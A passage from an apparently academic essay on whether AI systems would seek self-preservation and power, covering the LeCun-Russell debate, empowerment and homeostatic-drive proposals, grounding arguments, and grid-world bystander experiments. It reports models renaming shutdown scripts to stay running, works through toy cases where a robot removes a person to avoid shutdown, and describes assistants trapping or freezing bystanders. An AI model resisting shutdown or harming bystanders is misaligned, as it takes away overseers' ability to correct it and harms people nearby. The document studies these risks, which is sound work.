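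The evolutionary argument might also stop applying. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that people who imagine selfish, dominant AI systems usually appeal to instrumental convergence and neglect natural selection. Suppose a company runs equal numbers of two kinds of agent. Each month its staff delete 10% of one kind but only 5% of the other, which is harder to find, and then copy the survivors to restore the total. After two years, about 79% of the agents would be the harder-to-find kind, even if none of them had planned to avoid deletion. If the staff looked specifically for the harder-to-find agents and removed them first, selection would favour agents that were easy to delete.

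AI systems might protect themselves even if they have no evolved instincts. Zador and LeCun write that intelligence provides the means to a goal, not the goal itself. Bostrom would agree, since this is close to his orthogonality thesis. But Zador and LeCun still need to show that staying in operation won't be one of the means, and the history of elephants and orangutans gives little evidence about that.

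### Russell's exchange with LeCun

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where other researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion. Russell replied with a toy Markov decision process in which the agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that the agent had no hatred, no desire for power and "no built-in survival instinct".

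Zador objected that killing people would be risky, because others might retaliate or build robots to protect them. If pressing the button would create more risk to the coffee than it removed, the robot should not press it.

Russell correctly answered that Zador had changed the problem. Russell's example shows that an agent can have a reason to protect itself without having evolved, and Zador's objection doesn't affect that. But the example doesn't show how often real agents would have a strong enough reason to act. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, thinks nobody in the discussion realized that they should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is optimal in a given environment, or that an agent learns to seek it.

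LeCun first replied that once the robot had brought the coffee, its self-preservation instinct would disappear and people could turn it off. He thereby accepted that the robot would have a reason to protect itself until then. He then argued that only very foolish designers would leave safeguards out of the objective or have no way to add new ones. If those failed, he said, people could attack the machine physically or build a second machine to neutralize it. These arguments may give good reason to expect people to stay in control, but they don't support the claim that only evolved creatures will protect themselves.

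LeCun thought that machines would be easier to correct than people because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly. The convergence thesis calls this safeguard into question more directly than any other, since an agent that judges the future by its present goal has a reason to prevent the change. LeCun noted that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that a company could put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, whereas LeCun saw an ordinary correction. The example supports both views, but only up to a point, because Facebook's software wasn't planning how to avoid the correction.

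Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, tried to summarize the disagreement by suggesting that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was unwilling to take the remaining risk. By then they were debating whether people could control such machines and had largely stopped discussing where the survival instinct comes from.

LeCun came closest to defending the evolutionary argument when he claimed that instrumental subgoals influence behaviour much less than hardwired objectives. He asked how else one could explain why orangutans don't try to dominate others. One explanation is that a solitary animal gains little from doing so. For an agent that plans well, a subgoal matters as much as the goals that depend on it. If the coffee robot were otherwise certain to be shut down, it would give up almost all the value of the coffee to prevent that. Hardwired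 fear, by contrast, doesn't require an animal to plan well or have a task to finish.

LeCun also said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. That objection is much weaker now that language models work as agents and some have interfered with shutdown.

More recently, the philosopher Maarten Boudry used the evolutionary argument against the convergence thesis itself in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, published by Human Progress. He argues that the thesis relies too much on an analogy with evolved organisms, and that properly designed AI systems have conditional goals that people control from outside. But Russell's example doesn't use that analogy, and its agent received its goal entirely from outside. Always being able to change a system's goals would be a real protection, but it is the same safeguard LeCun relied on.

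Replying in the comments at Human Progress, someone who appears to be Boudry argues that shutdown resistance is something like role-play, because the same models resist in one set-up and comply in another. This inconsistency is good evidence against a fixed drive to stay on, but weaker evidence against instrumental self-preservation, which should also vary with the task and instructions.

### Whether subgoals require a living agent

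Someone who accepts Jonas's argument can object to the convergence thesis's assumption that the agent has final goals. On this view, a final goal has to be the agent's own. If goals can belong only to a system for which something is at stake, and only self-producing systems have anything at stake, then a robot has no final goals. Since an instrumental goal has to serve a final goal, the robot would have no subgoals either, only the goals that its designers attribute to it.

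However, the case for convergence requires only a system that ranks outcomes and chooses actions by how highly it ranks their likely outcomes, not one with goals in this demanding sense. The paperclip factory's controller installed a backup power supply because it calculated that it would make more paperclips that way. The calculation is the same whether engineers, training or a metabolism supplied the ranking. The controller would still install the backup if we called its ranking a target and reserved the word "goal" for organisms.

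The controller evaluates a change to its goal by how many paperclips would result. The defender might reply that a system should be indifferent to losing a goal that was never its own, but where the goal came from doesn't affect the controller's evaluation. Similarly, evolution gave parents their attachment to their children, but parents who learn this don't usually become willing to give it up.

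A better answer would be that systems without needs can't pursue their targets well enough for the thesis to matter. Froese and Ziemke connect concern with the frame problem, the problem of how an agent can tell which of the countless facts in a situation are relevant. A hungry animal's needs make food stand out. A robot without needs might never notice that a hand near its switch was important unless a designer had anticipated it. This would answer the convergence thesis because it predicts that such a robot would fail to protect itself even when doing so would help with its task.

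There was some evidence for this in 2009. Froese and Ziemke cite a remark by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, made about a decade earlier, that living systems behaved much more robustly and flexibly than any artificial system. The evidence now points the other way. Models in the shutdown tests recognized that a script would interrupt them, although the warning made this obvious. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face faced a much messier situation and still found effective means, even if they had no needs of their own.

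The distinction between intrinsic and instrumental self-preservation still matters to anyone who has to switch a machine off. Suppose a robot values delivering the coffee at 10 units and values nothing else. It would give up as much as 10 units to avoid certain shutdown before the delivery, and nothing to avoid it afterwards. If it also valued each further day of its own operation at 1 unit and expected to run for another 300 days, it would give up as much as 310 units before the delivery and 300 afterwards. Sending another robot to finish the delivery would remove all of the robot's reason to resist shutdown in the first case, but only a small part of it in the second.

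If Jonas is right, organisms are more like the robot that values its own operation, and current machines are easier to switch off because they have no such concern. Machines that had to keep themselves in existence could be harder to switch off. Some researchers nevertheless propose giving machines homeostatic needs, because they expect vulnerable machines to learn to care for others.

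## The view that vulnerable bodies lead to care for others

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose deliberately giving robots a survival drive. They object that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They think an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as a goal of its own, as organisms do. An organism survives through homeostasis, keeping quantities such as temperature within the range it needs to function.

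A metal robot has little to regulate if people keep it charged and repaired. Man and Damasio therefore suggest building robots from soft materials that contain sensors. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that such a robot could detect a cut in its skin and start to repair it. Man and Damasio expect a robot concerned with its survival to find its own solutions to new problems.

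They cite Omohundro's 2008 paper on AI drives and consider whether such a robot would be dangerous. They think it would not be, provided it has empathy, and they propose two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". A robot that followed only the first rule would have a reason to protect itself but not others. The second rule requires what they call an obligatory link between the robot's feelings and those of others.

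Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Man and Damasio, criticize work on artificial empathy for neglecting feeling. A machine might recognize distress or use a sympathetic voice without being affected by the distress, and they think this promotes sociopathic behaviour. They argue that AI systems need to be vulnerable as well as empathic. Two years later, some of the same researchers went further and suggested that care could develop out of vulnerability without anyone designing it as a separate goal.

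### The argument in four steps

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, give the argument in full. This is the current version of their paper on the drive to persist, which came up as an objection to the cost view. It combines reinforcement learning with ideas from the philosophers Heidegger and Nietzsche, and it runs roughly as follows:

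1. An embodied agent is part of its environment. The world can therefore change its sensors, its limbs and the process by which it makes decisions.
2. Unless the agent spends energy to prevent it, it drifts towards terminal states, because physical things tend to wear out and fall apart.
3. The agent therefore has to maintain itself. It can meet its future needs more reliably if it has more control over what happens, so it tries to keep its options open.
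4. Other vulnerable agents live in the same world. Keeping its own options open can include keeping theirs open too.

The first step is true of anything with thick embodiment, but the second doesn't explain why the agent would want to persist. A parked car also rusts, but it has no drive to stop rusting. Christov-Moore and colleagues point to evolution as evidence that these conditions produce such a drive, and suggest that artificial evolution might do the same. But then the drive would come largely from selection, and a body that rusted would not by itself give it to the paperclip controller.

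The last two steps are the most original. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe their paper as a research proposal, and it reports no experiments. The third step depends on a measure called empowerment.

### How empowerment works

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define empowerment as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors later register. Channel capacity is the largest amount of information that a sender can get through to a receiver. Here the agent is in effect sending a message to its own future. In a state *s*, its empowerment is:

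E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, and S′ is the state it later observes. H(S′) is the uncertainty about that state, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty left after learning the action. Their difference, I, is the mutual information. The agent's empowerment is the highest I that any way of choosing actions, p(a), could give.

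If nothing happens by chance and the agent can reach any of 8 states at will, its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An observer who knew only that the agent chose among the 8 at random would have 3 bits of uncertainty about the resulting state, and learning the action would remove it all. In a terminal state, every action leads to the same result, so empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. It is also 0 if the agent ends up in one of 8 states by pure chance, because its actions make no difference.

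Empowerment measures the options open to an agent, whether or not it uses them. Someone at the top of a mountain with eight paths down has more empowerment than someone halfway down one of them, even if both stand still. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, tested this with an agent in a small grid where some areas were locked. An agent that sought states with high empowerment first picked up a key, though it got no reward for doing so, and then went to the middle of the room, where it had the widest choice of places to go.

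Empowerment looks a lot like the power that Turner and colleagues study in their theorems, but it ignores what the agent wants, whereas their measure depends on how much of that the agent could get. Ji and colleagues asked how well empowerment predicts success at unknown tasks. They proved that if the number of states is finite and random rewards favour no state over another, an agent with more empowerment has a higher guaranteed minimum for its average reward when it picks its best skill.

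This minimum doesn't always rank states correctly. For example, an agent in one position can reach either of two places with certainty, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. In another position it can aim for any of three places, but it reaches its target only 80% of the time and otherwise lands in one of the other two, so it has about 0.66 bits. If the reward in each place is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the first position yields an average reward of about 0.56 and the second about 0.59, so the second is better despite its lower empowerment.

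The difference can be much larger when only some states matter to the agent. Ji and colleagues proved that empowerment can then be arbitrarily high while the agent gains almost nothing from it. For example, a robot locked in a room with ten lamps has 10 bits of empowerment because it can put the lamps in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements, but none of these arrangements charges its battery.

Looking further ahead would help this robot, because once its battery is flat its empowerment will be zero. Christov-Moore and colleagues agree that the time horizon matters. Sleep, for example, reduces an animal's control for a few hours but helps to keep it alive. But empowerment is hard to calculate over long horizons. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With five possible actions, an agent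 looking 20 steps ahead would have to consider about 95 trillion sequences, so in practice it has to approximate.

### The homeostatic drive

A homeostatic drive has a stopping point. If a robot's energy has a set point of 10 and is now at 6, the shortfall is 4. A meal of 3 units raises the robot's energy to 9 and cuts the shortfall to 1. A second meal of 3 would raise it to 12, leaving the robot worse off than after the first because its energy would be 2 too high. It should stop after one meal or look for a smaller second one.

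A paperclip maximizer never has enough paperclips, because another one always counts as an improvement. A homeostatic goal is met once the robot reaches its set point, which makes such goals attractive for safety. But the set point limits only how much the robot consumes, so the robot may still have reason to store a second meal for tomorrow.

Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to store much more. Suppose a storm will keep it indoors for at least a day, with a 50% chance after each day that the storm lasts another. If the robot needs one meal a day and has stored only one, it has a 50% chance of running out. With five meals the chance is about 3%, and with ten it is about 0.1%. Each extra meal halves the risk without removing it, much as Bostrom's agent could always check its 32 paperclips once more.

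How many meals the robot collects depends on how difficult and risky each one is to get. If every trip to collect one carried a 1% risk of a fatal accident, the robot would stop at six, because a seventh would reduce its risk of starving by only about 0.8 percentage points. If it could safely and easily take meals from a neighbour's store, it would have a reason to take them all. A limited appetite therefore makes large-scale acquisition less worthwhile only if getting or keeping reserves is also difficult or risky enough.

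A set point alone also doesn't make a robot preserve itself. If the robot's only goal is to keep its total shortfall as small as possible, and being off counts as having no shortfall, its best option is to be off. To make the robot preserve itself, its designer has to count shutdown as a serious failure. Christov-Moore and colleagues do this by defining the homeostatic drive partly as the avoidance of terminal states.

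A drive doesn't have to involve feeling either. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) compares a low battery to hunger and notes that a robot vacuum cleaner already responds by returning to its charger. It then asks how a robot with a low battery differs from one that feels bad about having a low battery. Man and Damasio's prediction that linking a robot's feelings to those of others will make it ethical assumes that the robot is capable of genuine feeling. Linking two battery readings might produce helpful behaviour without feeling, but that would depend on how engineers set up the link.

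### Irreversible losses and caution

Christov-Moore and colleagues measure how irreversible a change is by the energy or number of steps needed to undo it. Taking the lid off a glass jar is easy to reverse, but putting a smashed jar back together is extremely hard. They treat entering a terminal state as infinitely irreversible, because the agent can do nothing to leave it.

An agent that wants to keep its options open has a reason to avoid destroying things it might need. This caution is welcome, especially when the agent doesn't know what it will need. It might leave a forest standing because it could cut the trees down later but could not quickly regrow them.

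But an agent that cares only about its own options is cautious only about its own losses. Suppose a robot has 3 bits of empowerment, and there is a 10% chance that a person will switch it off for good. Its expected empowerment is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 bits. The person sometimes opens doors for it, so removing them would reduce its empowerment by 0.1 bits, to 2.9. The robot would therefore prefer to remove the person, even though this is also irreversible. If the person's help added more than 0.3 bits, the robot would accept the risk of being switched off.

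In this example, the robot's caution about being shut down gives it a reason to do something irreversible to someone else. Caution protects people only if the robot needs them or considers their losses as well as its own.

### Four routes to care

Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest several ways a body could make an agent care about others or behave as if it did. One is through cooperation, since agents that pool resources and share information can each gain more control than they would have alone. An agent that seeks empowerment may therefore end up helping others.

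Whether a robot that seeks empowerment will help its neighbour depends on its other options. Suppose each can reach 8 states alone, which gives each 3 bits of empowerment. If they help each other, each can reach 16 states and has 4 bits. If the robot forces the neighbour to work for it, the robot can reach 32 states and has 5 bits, while the neighbour has none. A robot that counts only its own empowerment will choose force. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an agent can increase its empowerment by compelling others, at the expense of theirs, and they expect social behaviour to depend heavily on circumstances.

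The robot would choose cooperation if it cared enough about the neighbour's empowerment. If it gave the neighbour's bits a weight *w* relative to its own, cooperation would be worth 4 + 4*w* and force would be worth 5, so it would cooperate whenever *w* was above 1/4. But *w* measures how much the robot cares about the neighbour's empowerment, so it has to come from something other than the robot's interest in its own options.

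Care for others might come from how the robot understands other agents. An agent that has learned to predict what happens to its own body may reuse that knowledge to predict what happens to others. Christov-Moore and colleagues think this could make its interests overlap with theirs.

Accurate prediction isn't the same as concern, however. A torturer may understand pain very well. This is close to the distinction the 2023 paper draws between recognizing feelings and being affected by them. For the robot to care, another agent's shortfall has to count as bad for the robot too, and the size of the effect matters. If it counts half as much as the robot's own, the robot will hand over spare energy but never a unit it needs. Giving up that unit would increase its own shortfall by 1 and reduce the effect of the other's by only 0.5. (Researchers have begun to test links of this kind in simulations.)

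The robot's knowledge of its own body could also mislead it. A robot that can replace a damaged hand within an hour might badly underestimate what losing a hand means to a person. Engineers could give it a more fragile body, but it would still lack experience of thirst, illness or grief.

Mortality provides a third route. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that an agent that can't live forever might try to persist by helping others who will outlive it. Many people do find meaning in children or in work that others will continue. But if an agent's final goal is its own survival, nothing that happens after its death can serve that goal. It would first have to see other agents as part of itself, and mortality doesn't explain why it would. A machine might also be able to outlast its body more directly, by copying its program into a new one.

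Finally, Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that facing similar problems will make it easier for people and machines to communicate their needs, risks and goals, and so make trust possible. The claim about communication is plausible, because a robot's behavior is easier to predict if it needs to recharge than if it has some obscure goal that training happened to produce.

Similar needs can also lead to conflict. If two people are stranded with one bottle of water, each understands the other's thirst and so expects the other to want the bottle. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that scarcity can lead to competition. If machines needed the same land and electricity as people, understanding their needs better might help people negotiate with them, but the amount of land would still be limited.

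### Empowerment as power-seeking

Critics of the proposal can object that an agent that maximizes its own empowerment is by definition seeking a kind of power. In the arguments for instrumental convergence, an agent wants more options because they help it achieve some other goal, and it may stop once it has done so. If empowerment is the goal itself, the agent never has a reason to stop.

The logarithm slows this down but sets no upper limit. Each additional option is worth less than the one before, but doubling the number of options always adds one bit, whether from 8 reachable states to 16 or from 1,024 to 2,048. A homeostatic drive, by contrast, can be satisfied, because a robot at its set point gains nothing from another meal. The third step of the argument moves from this kind of drive to one that can't be satisfied.

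Christov-Moore and colleagues describe an agent that seeks control so that it can keep meeting its needs. They don't say that empowerment has to replace the homeostatic drive. If meeting its needs remains the agent's reason, it would stop seeking control when more control no longer made it safer, or when getting more became too dangerous. This would be ordinary instrumental convergence with survival as the final goal. If designers reward empowerment directly, as some researchers do to encourage exploration, they remove even this limit.

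Like a coffee robot that values its own operation, an empowerment maximizer would have a reason to resist permanent shutdown even after finishing its task. If it adds up its empowerment over time and expects 3 bits at each of the next 100 steps, permanent shutdown would reduce its total by 300 bits. If people reliably switched it back on after ten steps, the total would fall by only about 30 bits, so a promise to restart it would reduce its resistance without removing it.

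A defender of the proposal might answer that people wouldn't need an off switch for such machines. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that alignment may not require people to impose constraints from outside, because embodied machines would already share the constraints people live under. People generally trust each other without off switches, partly because they can hurt and help each other.

This may be a reasonable hope for machines that do care. But people need an off switch most when they are wrong about what a machine cares about, or when the machine is wrong about what would help them. A caring robot that misunderstood an emergency might resist shutdown more firmly than an indifferent one, because it would believe it was protecting someone. People also rely on laws and roughly equal strength to restrain one another, and a machine with far greater abilities would have less to fear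 from the law or from people's strength.

### Empowering one person at another's expense

Alternatively, a machine could maximize a person's empowerment instead of its own. It would try to make it easier for the person to do many different things, so it wouldn't have to work out what the person wants. It would also have no direct reason to gain power for itself. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when somebody else is nearby.

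Yang and colleagues built five-by-five grid worlds with walls, boxes, an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a series of goals. The assistant learned either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Yang and colleagues counted the bystander as disempowered if its actions had less influence on what happened next than with an assistant that moved at random.

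They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box without having a body in the grid | 31% | 58% |
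| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants had any reason to harm the bystander. In one layout, an assistant that could only push ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In another, an assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it would not have helped the user. An assistant that could freeze the bystander often did so when the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inference assistant froze the bystander much more often because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation treated those movements as random from the start, so the assistant using it had less reason to stop them.

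With the empowerment objective, the assistant that could push and pull harmed the bystander in more layouts than the one without a body. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant without a body had more ways to help the user and so got in the bystander's way less often. The experiment doesn't test Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument, because nothing in the grid could damage the assistant and it had no needs of its own. But an assistant with a body can obstruct people by taking up space, which a program on a server can't do.

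Yang and colleagues then tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weight. In 106 of 110 new layouts, an assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The combined objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The designers also had to decide whom the assistant should consider and how much weight to give each of them. Yang and colleagues say there is no agreed right answer on the weights, and that the method becomes harder to apply as the number of bystanders grows.

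## The view that goals need grounding in perception and action

The coffee robot could recognize its off switch, and the robot with a homeostatic drive could tell which objects were meals. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think an agent can't really represent such things unless it has learned about them through its own perception and movement (sensorimotor grounding). If they are right, a system trained only on text might write fluently about off switches but be unable to treat one as a real object that could stop it.

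### The symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean something to the program itself. A program may store the words "off switch" and combine them with other words, but it does so by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. People supply the meaning when they read the output, so Harnad called it "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters.

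*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes Harnad's proposed solution to the problem. A system first forms iconic representations, which are transformed copies of the patterns that objects produce on its senses. It then reduces these to categorical representations, which let it identify what kind of thing it is sensing. Together they ground a small set of basic symbols, which the system can combine to build all its others. For example, a robot that had learned "button", "press" and "stop moving" from experience could understand an off switch as a button that makes the robot stop moving when someone presses it, even if nobody had ever pressed the switch.

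Harnad's problem resembles the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle criticized neural networks as well as rule-based programs, whereas Harnad criticized only programs that manipulate symbols and saw neural networks as part of the solution. Language models are neural networks, but the grounding problem still applies to them. According to *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022), several authors have extended it to other kinds of representation. A model that has learned only how words go with other words is in much the same position as the reader of the dictionary.

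### Dreyfus and Brooks

Harnad wanted to connect symbols to the world, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that intelligence depended mainly on symbols.

Dreyfus drew on Heidegger and the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that people cope with most situations through bodily skill, not by applying rules to stored facts. In one of Merleau-Ponty's examples, a visitor to a gallery moves to the distance from which a painting looks best, without first representing that distance and planning how to reach it. Dreyfus thought that AI researchers kept running into the problem of common sense and mistook each working program for a step towards solving it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon, an analogy that Dreyfus borrowed and *Why AI is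 Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) repeats.

In the 1980s, Brooks built robots that had no central model of their surroundings. Several simple layers of control ran at once, each linking sensors directly to motors. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Brooks held that the world is its own best model, since a robot can look again whenever it needs to know something. A robot from his laboratory roamed the offices at MIT and collected empty drink cans without a plan for collecting them. By the definitions behind the convergence thesis, such a robot has hardly any subgoals, and it would protect its off switch only if an engineer added a layer to do so.

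### Learning by acting

*Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024) applies similar ideas to generative AI. It describes organisms in terms of active inference, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will register. If a prediction is wrong, the organism can revise it or act to make it come true. *Active inference goes to school* gives body temperature as an example of what an organism expects. On this theory, a person expects to be at about 37°C, and someone who gets cold puts on a coat to bring the senses back into line with that prediction.

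Language models also learn by predicting, but the text they predict comes from people's activity. An organism has to predict and control the results of its own actions, so it tests its model of the world every time it acts. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that this is essential for genuine understanding. They add that purposive interaction gives organisms "a sense of mattering" (from the article's highlights, reproduced in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction*, 2024). They suggest that future AI systems might learn by acting before, or instead of, learning passively.

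Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* why the order of development could matter. A child handles cups before learning the word "fragile". Engineers often do the reverse with robots, starting from a language model, then adding images and movements, and ending with a much shorter period of practice. Animals have needs and goals from the start, whereas people usually give an AI system its goals later.

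### Mitchell on intelligence and Miller on agency

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, criticizes an assumption she finds in almost all work on AI, that intelligence is separable from the body. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, stated it openly. They claimed that a physical symbol system, by which they meant something much like a digital computer, "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Mitchell also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who believed that deliberate reasoning works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it.

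Mitchell's evidence is weaker now than it was in 2021, when she listed holding a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement among the things that people find easy and machines find hardest. Language models have since become good at conversation without having bodies, so at least some abilities that seemed to depend on sensorimotor knowledge don't require a system to acquire that knowledge first-hand.

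In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned researchers against giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", because they would be assuming what they still had to show. Mitchell also criticizes this habit, and finds it in a remark by DeepMind's Demis Hassabis that the goal of AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program, was to beat the best human players. By the same reasoning, researchers who call something in a program a goal still have to show that it steers what the program does.

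Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, a master's thesis from the University of Amsterdam, treats AlphaGo differently. For Miller, an agent acts on an external world, expects some outcome, and can compare what it expected with what happens. AlphaGo tries to win and predicts how the board will look after a move, so it counts as an agent, though a very limited one because its whole world is a game. Miller argues that a language model such as GPT-4 is not an agent because it produces likely text without intending any particular effect.

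Miller argues in the thesis that agency requires a sense of embodiment, but not a body. Miller calls something embodied if it is a physical thing that can sense the world and directly control some objects in it. A brain in a vat that received signals from a simulated world would not be embodied, because the objects it controlled would not be physical. It could still be an agent, because its expectations about the simulated world could turn out to be wrong. A dreamer could not be an agent within a dream, because the dreamer's own mind produces everything in it, so expecting to catch a ball and catching it are the same event. Someone who had never had any sensation, even of their own limbs moving, couldn't be an agent either, since they could never learn what their actions did.

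At one point, Miller says that an agent must believe it is embodied. This seems too strong, since AlphaGo presumably has no beliefs about having a body. Her examples support the weaker condition that an agent needs feedback from something outside itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues similarly allow that even ordinary simulated agents have a formal level of embodiment.

### Whether an ungrounded system can have subgoals

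Miller discusses subgoals directly, as explained below, but Harnad, Dreyfus and Brooks were not writing about instrumental convergence. One can still construct two arguments about subgoals from the tradition they belong to. The argument from representation runs as follows:

1. To pursue something as a means, an agent must represent it and its effect on the goal.
2. A representation is about a thing in the world only if the agent's own perception and action connect it to that thing.
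3. A system without sensorimotor grounding has no such connection to its off switch, its power supply or itself.
4. Therefore it can't pursue staying on or acquiring resources as a means.

The first step is close to Arbital's condition that a system must model itself as a program before it can identify more computing power as useful. The other steps are harder to defend.

Step 3 is harder to defend for AI agents that act through software tools. In the shutdown tests, a model could list the files in a folder, find the script that would stop it, rename the script and list the files again to check that the change had worked. The model's own actions then connected the word "script" in its reasoning to a particular file. The forum post *critique of some recent philosophy of llms minds* makes a related point about conversation, arguing that language models use language to interact with the world,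 even though their grounding is very different from that of people, who have more senses.

*Predictive Minds*, which treats language models as unusual active inference agents, found that they lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects of those actions. It predicted that this loop might soon close, and listed greater self-awareness among the possible consequences. A model that runs commands and reads the results now has such a loop. If an engineer also gives it a task, it seems to meet Miller's condition for limited agency. This extends her argument, however, and she does not count language models themselves as agents.

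Feedback through software connects a model more closely to some things than to others. The model can detect when a file changes, but it can't feel a processor overheat or see a technician walk towards a plug. This limits the reply only partly, because many of the resources a software agent could use are digital. The agent can check an account balance, spend some of the money and check again, or request more computing power and measure how much faster its program runs.

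People take precautions against dying, although no animal has experienced its own death. On Harnad's account, they can build the idea of death from experiences they have had, such as falling asleep and seeing other people die. Defenders of the argument could object that the model has never experienced its own permanent shutdown, but a software agent that has observed other programs stop could build an idea of its own shutdown in a similar way.

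Sensorimotor grounding doesn't guarantee that an agent can represent its own shutdown either. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues discuss *C. elegans*, a worm with fewer than 400 neurons. When researchers immobilized a worm and recorded its neurons, they still ran through patterns corresponding to crawling forward, reversing and turning. Pezzulo and colleagues regard this as a minimal grounded model, but it represents mainly the worm's own movements and very little of the outside world, so the worm almost certainly can't represent being shut down.

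Another reply doesn't dispute the theory of meaning but denies that it matters for behaviour. Suppose a system predicts that it will give five correct answers if it leaves a shutdown script alone and ten if it renames the script, and it chooses the action with the higher number. It will rename the script and, if its predictions are accurate, keep running. The people who wanted to shut it down would have the same problem whether or not its internal states were really about the script. This reply leaves open whether the system understands anything, but it shows that the convergence thesis needs only representations that are good enough to guide action. Even if step 2 is true, then, step 4 doesn't follow in any sense that matters for safety.

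Given this reply, the argument from representation can only be a prediction that ungrounded systems will choose means badly. That is plausible for some physical tasks. For example, a robot that knows the word "fragile" only from text may grip a cup too hard. A lack of grounding could also explain some of Gemini's confusion about the shutdown warning in the maths test, but clearer instructions removed its resistance without giving it any new senses. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues consider it unclear whether passive training will run into fundamental limits, and they allow that active and passive learning might lead to similar representations in some domains, such as space.

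Even if ungrounded systems are bad at pursuing subgoals, that would protect people only until engineers grounded them. Miller recommends grounding them because she thinks sensing and manipulating the physical world could help AI systems learn from less data and reason better about causes. She expects agents with more kinds of sensory information to be able to pursue a more complex range of subgoals. She tentatively suggests that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind might behave as if it wanted to preserve itself.

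### Whether grounded goals stay local

The argument from locality accepts that grounded agents have subgoals, but holds that these will be more modest than the thesis assumes:

1. A grounded agent perceives its surroundings in terms of what its body can do there.
2. It forms goals by choosing among these possibilities according to how they would improve its present state.
3. The possibilities depend on its body and location, and its state improves only until its needs are met.
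4. Its goals are therefore local and limited, so it has little use for unlimited time or resources.

Psychologists call the possibilities in the first step affordances. A branch that a monkey can climb may be no use to a cow. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues describe an animal's decisions as a competition among affordances, in which the animal compares the likely results of running to different places or grasping different things. They don't conclude that grounded agents will have modest goals, so the last step goes beyond their account.

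Lynn, Loyall and Niehaus come closer to the conclusion because they make a claim about goals in general. They argue from an evolutionary perspective that the brain's base goal is to keep the body's physiology within a functional range, and that all other goals are refinements of it. A disturbance to the body motivates each goal, and recovery signals that the agent has achieved it. If so, every goal has a natural stopping point. But the agent may still have use for extra resources, as when a robot that needs one meal a day stores ten in case of a storm.

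The argument is weakest at its third step, because an agent can change what it is able to do. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues include future affordances in their account, and one of their examples, a monkey walking out along a branch so that it will be able to reach a piece of fruit, is plainly a subgoal. Similarly, suppose a warehouse robot can reach 20 boxes from the floor, 60 with a ladder and 500 with the key to the storeroom. If it doesn't know which box it will need tomorrow, it has a reason to get the ladder and the key, although it thinks about both only in terms of what its body could do with them. Christov-Moore and colleagues even describe empowerment as a measure of how broad and accessible an agent's affordances are. An agent whose goals concern its affordances might therefore want more of them without limit.

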